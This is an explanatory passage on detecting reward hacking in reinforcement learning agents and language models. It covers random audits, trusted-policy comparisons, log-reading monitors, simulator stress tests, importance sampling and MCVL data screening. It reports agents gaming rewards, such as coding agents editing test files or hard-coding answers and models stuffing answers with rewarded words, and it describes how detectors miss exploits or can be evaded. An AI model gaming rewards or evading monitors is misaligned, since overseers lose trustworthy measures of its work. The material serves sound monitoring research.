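Few teams can forecast exploit-free returns accurately enough to recognise an exploit from the return alone, so most need other evidence. The quickest checks take an afternoon to set up, while the most demanding can quadruple training time or require a real robot.

### A second measure and a random audit

A good start is to log a measure of the task that isn't part of the reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid with a reward for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. A log of how far the plane had flown would have immediately shown that it wasn't moving forward.

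Energy is a useful measure for the invented robot because a floor that stays still can't add energy to a robot walking on it, and a springy floor can return only what the robot has put in. The engineer can therefore log the motors' work alongside the robot's mechanical energy. Suppose the robot weighs 10 kg and the foot-contact flaw accelerates it from 1 m/s to 3 m/s. Its kinetic energy rises by ½ × 10 × (3² − 1²) = 40 joules. If the motors did only 5 joules of work and the robot's height didn't change, the floor must have supplied the other 35 joules.

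This check works no matter how little the exploit adds to the return, as long as the imbalance is larger than the simulator's ordinary numerical errors. But it detects only one kind of flaw. It misses a floor with too much friction, which lets the robot push harder without adding energy, and it misses a robot that stands still to collect a bonus for staying upright.

The measure should stay out of the reward, since an agent that trains on it may learn to exploit it too. It may also add little to a direct check of the behaviour. In *EvilGenie*, where coding agents could hard-code answers or edit the test files, a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting such cheating in clear cases. Adding tests that the agents hadn't seen improved detection only minimally.

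Watching episodes takes more time, but it can reveal exploits that nobody thought to measure. If a share p of episodes contains an exploit, the chance that n random episodes all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a team needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Episodes with the exploit | Random episodes to watch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

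If the robot's episodes last 20 seconds, 149 of them take about 50 minutes. The figure of 149 assumes that the reviewer recognises the exploit every time. A reviewer who recognises it four times in five needs 186 episodes.

People recognize a flaw more easily when they know what to look for. Wang, Hao and colleagues checked the onsets in CHERRL by having five of the paper's authors label 120 answers without seeing the training step or score. Any two of them chose the same label (absent, weak or dominant) 85% of the time. But they worked from a definition of the rewarded feature, which someone watching a robot for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

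An engineer should watch some of the highest-scoring episodes and some chosen at random. The highest-scoring episodes are the better place to look for a large exploit. If 2% of the robot's 20,000 episodes contain the 200-point exploit, the top 149 include about 91 of those episodes, while a random 149 include about three. With the 40-point exploit, the top 149 still include about eight. But if an exploit earns a steady 1,010 points whenever the robot uses it, none of the top 149 would contain it, because they all score above about 1,240. A random sample would be as likely to include it as before.

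Sampling more heavily from recent checkpoints also helps, because many exploits become more common during training. If 2% of all episodes are exploited and they all come from the last 50 of the 200 checkpoints, the rate in those 50 is 8%, and 36 random episodes from them have about a 95% chance of including at least one exploited episode.

### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

A program can take over some of the monitoring from people by comparing the agent with a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test this idea on their traffic and COVID simulations. They let an unknown policy act and calculated what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation, every ten steps in the traffic task and every step in the COVID task.

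Each policy assigns a probability to every possible action, so the comparison is between two sets of probabilities, P and Q. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which for separate actions a is

½ × Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

One measure of the distance between the trusted and unknown policies is 0 when they match and 1 when they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy brakes with 10% probability and the unknown one with 90%, the distance is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with an equal mixture of the two. The detectors used either the mean distance over an episode or the range from the smallest distance to the largest.

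One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the benchmark left out ambiguous cases. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, badly weighted reward | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
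| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, badly weighted reward | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and an engineer couldn't know in advance which detector to choose. In the COVID task, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. If the policies acted alike on most other days, the mean would have diluted that difference, while the range would have preserved it.

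The figures are also rough because there were so few policies. Six problematic and seven acceptable COVID policies make 42 pairs, so an AUROC of 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 pairs correctly. On the first traffic task, all three detectors had a best F1 score of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies without looking at them gives the same score, since the precision is 0.7 and the recall is 1.

More policies would make these figures more reliable, but a distance still can't show whether a policy's difference is harmful. Suppose the robot's policy chooses the angle at which its feet land, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Shifting the average angle by 6 degrees towards the flaw gives a Hellinger distance of 0.39 from the trusted gait. Shifting it by 6 degrees the other way also gives 0.39, even if the robot walks better as a result.

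*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested a penalty in four small grid games, subtracting it from each policy's return in proportion to the policy's distance from a safe policy. A useful penalty would rank the best honest policy above both the safe policy and one that exploits the reward. In one game, no penalty weight did this for any of ten seeds with either of two distance measures. In another, the share of seeds with a suitable weight ranged from 40% to 100%. When the best honest policy is further from the safe policy than the exploit is, a penalty large enough to stop the exploit also stops the honest improvement.

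### Comparing early behaviour with late behaviour

Comparing later episodes with early ones from the same training run can also reveal an exploit that looks harmless in a single episode but becomes steadily more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent to look for such changes in CHERRL's training logs. It could read the prompts, answers, scoring instructions and overall scores at each step, but not the separate bonus that would have revealed the exploit.

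The agent compares answers from early and late in training and guesses what has changed. It then writes code to count the suspected feature at different training steps, narrows down when the feature became common, and checks the high-scoring answers. If no guess holds up, it finishes without raising an alert.

The researchers compared it with a simpler monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, giving three answers for each. A second version of the monitor also had access to the score.

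| Run | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | Single-step monitor | Monitor with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | missed | missed |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | missed | missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed | missed |

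The log-reading agent found an exploit in all six runs. It was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because the fixed layout spread slowly. In the run that rewarded certain words, it correctly reported that the model was stuffing its answers with the word "empower".

Both monitors missed the same three runs. A health answer that ends with a kind wish looks fine on its own, and only a comparison with earlier answers shows that nearly all health answers now end that way. The small samples must also have made the exploits harder to catch. If 20% of answers contain an exploit, a sample of three has only a 49% chance of including at least one. The monitor that saw the score caught the same number of runs as the one that didn't, and its total error on the other three was higher, at 300 steps compared with 217.

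General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also found exploits in all six runs, although some repeated trials raised no alert. They were less reliable at identifying when an exploit began. One put the start of the fixed layout at step 121 instead of 301, and another put the start of self-praise in health answers at step 158 instead of 460.

All six runs contained an exploit, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. An agent looking for what changed during training will always find something, because ordinary learning also changes behaviour. CHERRL's two runs without an exploit would have made a useful test.

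A robotics team could make the same comparison with contact forces, landing angles and stride lengths from checkpoint 20 and checkpoint 180. Most will have changed for good reasons. Feet that increasingly strike the ground at one odd angle deserve a closer look, especially if the speed gain comes just after each strike. The comparison would miss an exploit that was already common at checkpoint 20, or anything the log doesn't record.

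### Changing the judge or the simulator

A team can also expose an exploit by changing something that the intended behaviour shouldn't depend on. If a vision model judges whether a robot has grasped an object, the team can move the camera. The gripper that appeared to hold an object only when viewed from the front would fail this test. For a simulated walker, the team can shorten the simulator's time step or run the policy in a different physics engine. A shorter time step would probably have stopped the vibrating creatures from gaining free energy by sinking into the floor.

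This test has an advantage over comparing training runs because it compares each policy with itself. If the engineer runs one of the robot's checkpoints for 100 episodes in the original simulator and 100 in a changed one, and each average return has a standard error of 10 points, the drop between them has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. Running a trusted policy in both simulators shows how much return the change costs a policy that walks as intended. The difference between the two drops has a standard error of 20 points.

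If the change removes the flaw, a 200-point exploit stands out by ten standard errors. A 40-point exploit stands out by only two, but running 400 episodes in each condition raises that to four. Comparing the robot with runs from other seeds couldn't reveal the 40-point exploit with any number of episodes, because even runs without an exploit settle about 70 points apart.

Policies that don't use an exploit can also differ in how well they cope with a change. One gait may lose 100 points on a slightly softer floor while another loses 20. Similarly, Muratore and colleagues' policies that failed on real machines could have been exploiting the simulator or just coping poorly with the change. An engineer who plans to build the robot will want to fix either problem, so a false alarm is still useful.

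The 2026 revision of Shihab and colleagues' study takes its title from evaluator stress tests of this general kind. The original version reports precision and recall for six detectors that don't change the evaluator, so those figures don't measure how well such tests work.

Testing on a real robot is the most convincing way to check whether a policy exploits the simulator, but it is slow, the robot can break, and results vary from day to day. It also can't expose an exploit of the reward's definition. For example, the racing boat that circled a lagoon for points would score just as well with more accurate water physics. Testing in a different physics engine misses any flaw that both engines share, such as treating the ground as perfectly rigid.

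### Searching for exploits while they are rare

Most checks only work once the agent uses an exploit often enough for somebody to see it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to detect exploits earlier with importance sampling, which makes a rare event artificially common and then corrects for the change.

The robot gives a simple example. About 0.135% of its landings are at least 9 degrees steeper than average and trigger the flaw. Instead of waiting for such landings, the engineer makes the average landing 9 degrees steeper, so that half of them trigger the flaw. Each of those landings then counts only as much as

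(its probability under the real policy) / (its probability under the altered policy).

A landing exactly 9 degrees steep has a weight of about 0.011. Averaging the weights over 100 landings, with zeros for those that don't trigger the flaw, gives an estimate of 0.135% with a typical error of 18%. Ordinary sampling would need about 22,000 landings to be as accurate.

EleutherAI applied the idea to a language model solving coding problems that had faulty checkers. The researchers supplied the first few words of the model's reasoning, chosen to lead towards an exploit, and let the model continue. They then weighted each successful exploit by how likely the model was to write those words itself.

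The openings have to be ones the model is likely to write, or their weights will be tiny. The researchers therefore trained a copy of the model on solutions that used exploits, with the reasoning left out. When they let this copy reason again, it often reasoned its way to an exploit in much the same style as the original model. Five-word openings from the copy led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts at the first checkpoint, compared with 0.5% for openings that another language model wrote.

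The estimates were still far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint the model exploited the checkers in about 3 attempts out of 10,000, while the estimate was 3 in a billion. Later estimates were much closer but could be too high, and one reached 1.4, which is impossible for a probability.

The researchers found a likely reason in the model's reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", so the model seemed to have stumbled on them. Openings about cheating missed this accidental route, which was more common at that stage. An engineer who tested only steep landings would make the same mistake if the robot usually triggered the flaw by slipping sideways.

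The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The slope of the estimates over the first three checkpoints separated the exploits that later passed a rate of 10% from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC was 0.90 with only the first two checkpoints, and 0.52 with all three when the openings came from another language model.

But there were only 16 cases, and the ten negative ones came mostly from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was much easier than predicting what a real run will do. The main model also learned by imitating examples of exploits instead of through reinforcement learning. A simulated robot would at least make the method easier to try, since an engineer can start thousands of episodes with a foot already near a suspicious angle, but the search would cover only the flaws that somebody thought to look for.

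### Screening the data before the agent learns from it

All these checks detect an exploit after training has begun to reinforce it. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) is meant to keep the exploit out of the training data. It works with agents that store their experience in a buffer and learn by repeatedly sampling from it. Each entry, called a transition, records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

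MCVL begins with data that contain no exploits. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come. It then processes each new transition as follows:

1. It compares the actual reward with the predicted one. If the difference is below a threshold, the transition goes straight into the buffer.
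2. If the reward is more surprising, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps. One copy trains with the new transition and the other without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. If the copy that trained with the transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise MCVL discards it and resets the environment.

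The score for an episode of n steps is

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ),

with the sum running over the steps from 0 to n − 1. R is the predicted reward, Q is the predicted value of everything after step n, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The actual reward from the suspicious transition doesn't enter the score, which is how an exploit can come out behind.

In one test game, for example, an agent earns 1 point for moving a box up and loses 1 for moving it down. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives 5 points, and the agent has to push the box down to collect them repeatedly. The copy that trains on the 5-point reward learns to do this. The frozen reward model comes from a version without that cell, so it counts mainly the downward pushes and gives the copy a low score. When the researchers moved the bonus to the top, where collecting it didn't interfere with the task, MCVL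 admitted every transition.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning* tested its method, MCVL, on four grid games and three simulated control tasks, with ten seeds for each. The control tasks included the ant and cheetah with false sensor bonuses, and an arm that could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a hidden spot for 15 steps. Agents trained the ordinary way exploited the rewards, while MCVL agents reached about the same true performance as agents trained on the true reward.

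The checks need a lot of computation. With the settings used for most of the grid games, a single check takes at least 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps, so it is impractical for MCVL to check every transition on a large task. Checking only surprising rewards kept the slowdown on the control tasks to between 1.8 and 4.2 times. The arm took 135 minutes instead of 75, the ant 206 instead of 68, and the cheetah 272 instead of 65.

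The researchers also tried comparing the policy before and after a single training update, which would have taken much less computation but didn't reliably prevent exploits. One update barely changes what the agent does, so the two policies score almost the same. The behaviour changes only once the value function has begun to assign higher value to the exploit. By then the reward model also predicts the extra reward, so the evaluator rates the change as an improvement. Training a separate copy for hundreds or thousands of steps shows how the new data would change the agent's behaviour before the evaluator's scoring changes.

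The second copy also matters. An early version of MCVL compared a single trained copy with the current agent, and the copy sometimes did better only because it had trained for longer.

MCVL's guarantee depends on how accurate the evaluator is, which nobody can measure without knowing the true return. If the evaluator's score is always within ε of a policy's true return, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. For the robot, an evaluator accurate to within 50 points would guarantee the rejection of exploits that lower the true return by more than 100 points.

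A simpler method often did as well. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from the predicted rewards without the checks. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a game where the agent should avoid a punishment cell even when its supervisor is absent, nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward. In one run with the ant, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model and its true performance collapsed. A team with clean early data could reasonably try the frozen model first and compare the results with another measure of the task.

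### What MCVL lets through

MCVL can only reject behaviour that its evaluator already ranks below honest behaviour. In the boat race, reward normally comes from hitting targets, so a reward model trained on ordinary laps would learn that targets are valuable and score the circling boat highly. It would also score an exploit highly if the initial data already contained that exploit.

Small bonuses can pass without a check. If the 40-point exploit spreads its gain evenly over 1,000 steps, it adds 0.04 to each reward. The threshold was 0.05 in the grid games, where rewards were scaled between −1 and 1, and 2.0 for the ant and cheetah. Setting the threshold to zero closes this gap but requires checking every transition.

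The foot-contact flaw would probably go undetected even then. The robot's reward is its forward speed, which the simulator reports correctly. The error is in the physics that made the robot so fast. A reward model given the robot's speed would therefore be unlikely to make a large prediction error. If a check ran anyway, both copies would run in the same faulty simulator, and the one that had learned the exploit would go faster and score higher. Running the copies in a more accurate simulator might fix this, but a team that has one could train the robot in it instead.

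In one of the grid games, the agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL prevented this exploit only when the researchers gave it a model of the game that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. A learned model was good enough in the box game, but the other tasks used the true dynamics for scoring.

Harmless changes can also make the evaluator less accurate. Increasing the number of supervisors in the punishment game from one to ten changed only the picture, but it made the reward model's predictions inaccurate, so MCVL caught exploits less consistently. A robot's evaluator could also become less accurate when a new gait takes the robot into unfamiliar states.

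### Responding to an alarm

When any of these checks raises an alarm, the team should pause training before the agent develops the suspicious behaviour further. Saving the agent, its buffer and its training settings lets the team resume the run where it stopped if the alarm turns out to be false.

The reviewer can then watch the flagged episodes, a random sample from the same checkpoint and some episodes from before the estimated onset. Running the checkpoint in a changed simulator is a sensible next test. If the gait is legitimate, the team resumes training and updates the baseline.

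If the behavior is an exploit, the team has to repair the flaw behind it, which for the robot is in the simulator's foot contacts. The exploiting checkpoint is worth keeping as a test of the repair. Suppose its gait earned a return of 1,200 with the flaw and should earn 900 without it. If the gait still earns 1,200 after the repair, the flaw is still there.

If a team can't find the cause, it has to decide what to do with the flagged data. In MCVL's box game experiments, discarding flagged transitions prevented exploits more effectively than keeping them with a large negative reward. The punished transitions built up in the buffer and discouraged the exploit in the trained copies too, so the copies no longer showed where a new exploiting transition would lead. This drawback is specific to detectors that rely on such forecasts.

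Discarding every surprising reward without a further check also worked poorly, because the agent lost useful information and never reached the best performance. Resetting the environment after a rejection mattered too, because otherwise the agent could reach the exploit again in the same episode, and MCVL sometimes failed to catch it the second time.

Training an agent against a detector, through penalties or data filtering, can teach it to exploit the reward in ways the detector misses. A team that does this should keep at least one check, such as the random audit, out of training.

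The last step is to return to an earlier checkpoint, which must predate the exploit's onset, not just the alarm. In the growth model with k = 0.05, the cumulative sum detects the 200-point exploit at about step 82, but the exploit already appears in 1% of episodes at step 46 and 3% at step 70.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint without a repair only delays the exploit, which would grow from 1% of episodes to half again in 92 steps. With the repair, continuing to train should remove the exploit, but that may take longer than going back. Suppose the team notices the exploit at step 138, when it appears in half of the episodes, and the repair makes the exploiting gait earn 100 points less than honest walking. The model then needs about 184 more steps to reduce the exploit's share to 1%, while returning to step 46 means repeating only 92 steps.

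The restored checkpoint needs its own audit. Finding no exploit in 149 random episodes suggests that it occurs in fewer than 2% of episodes, but does not rule it out. If the agent learns from a buffer, the team also has to delete or rescore the data collected in the faulty simulator, or the agent will keep learning from the old rewards. The return alarm needs a new baseline too. If walking without an exploit averages 980 in the repaired simulator, an alarm still set for an average of 1,000 would miss the first 20 points gained from the next exploit.
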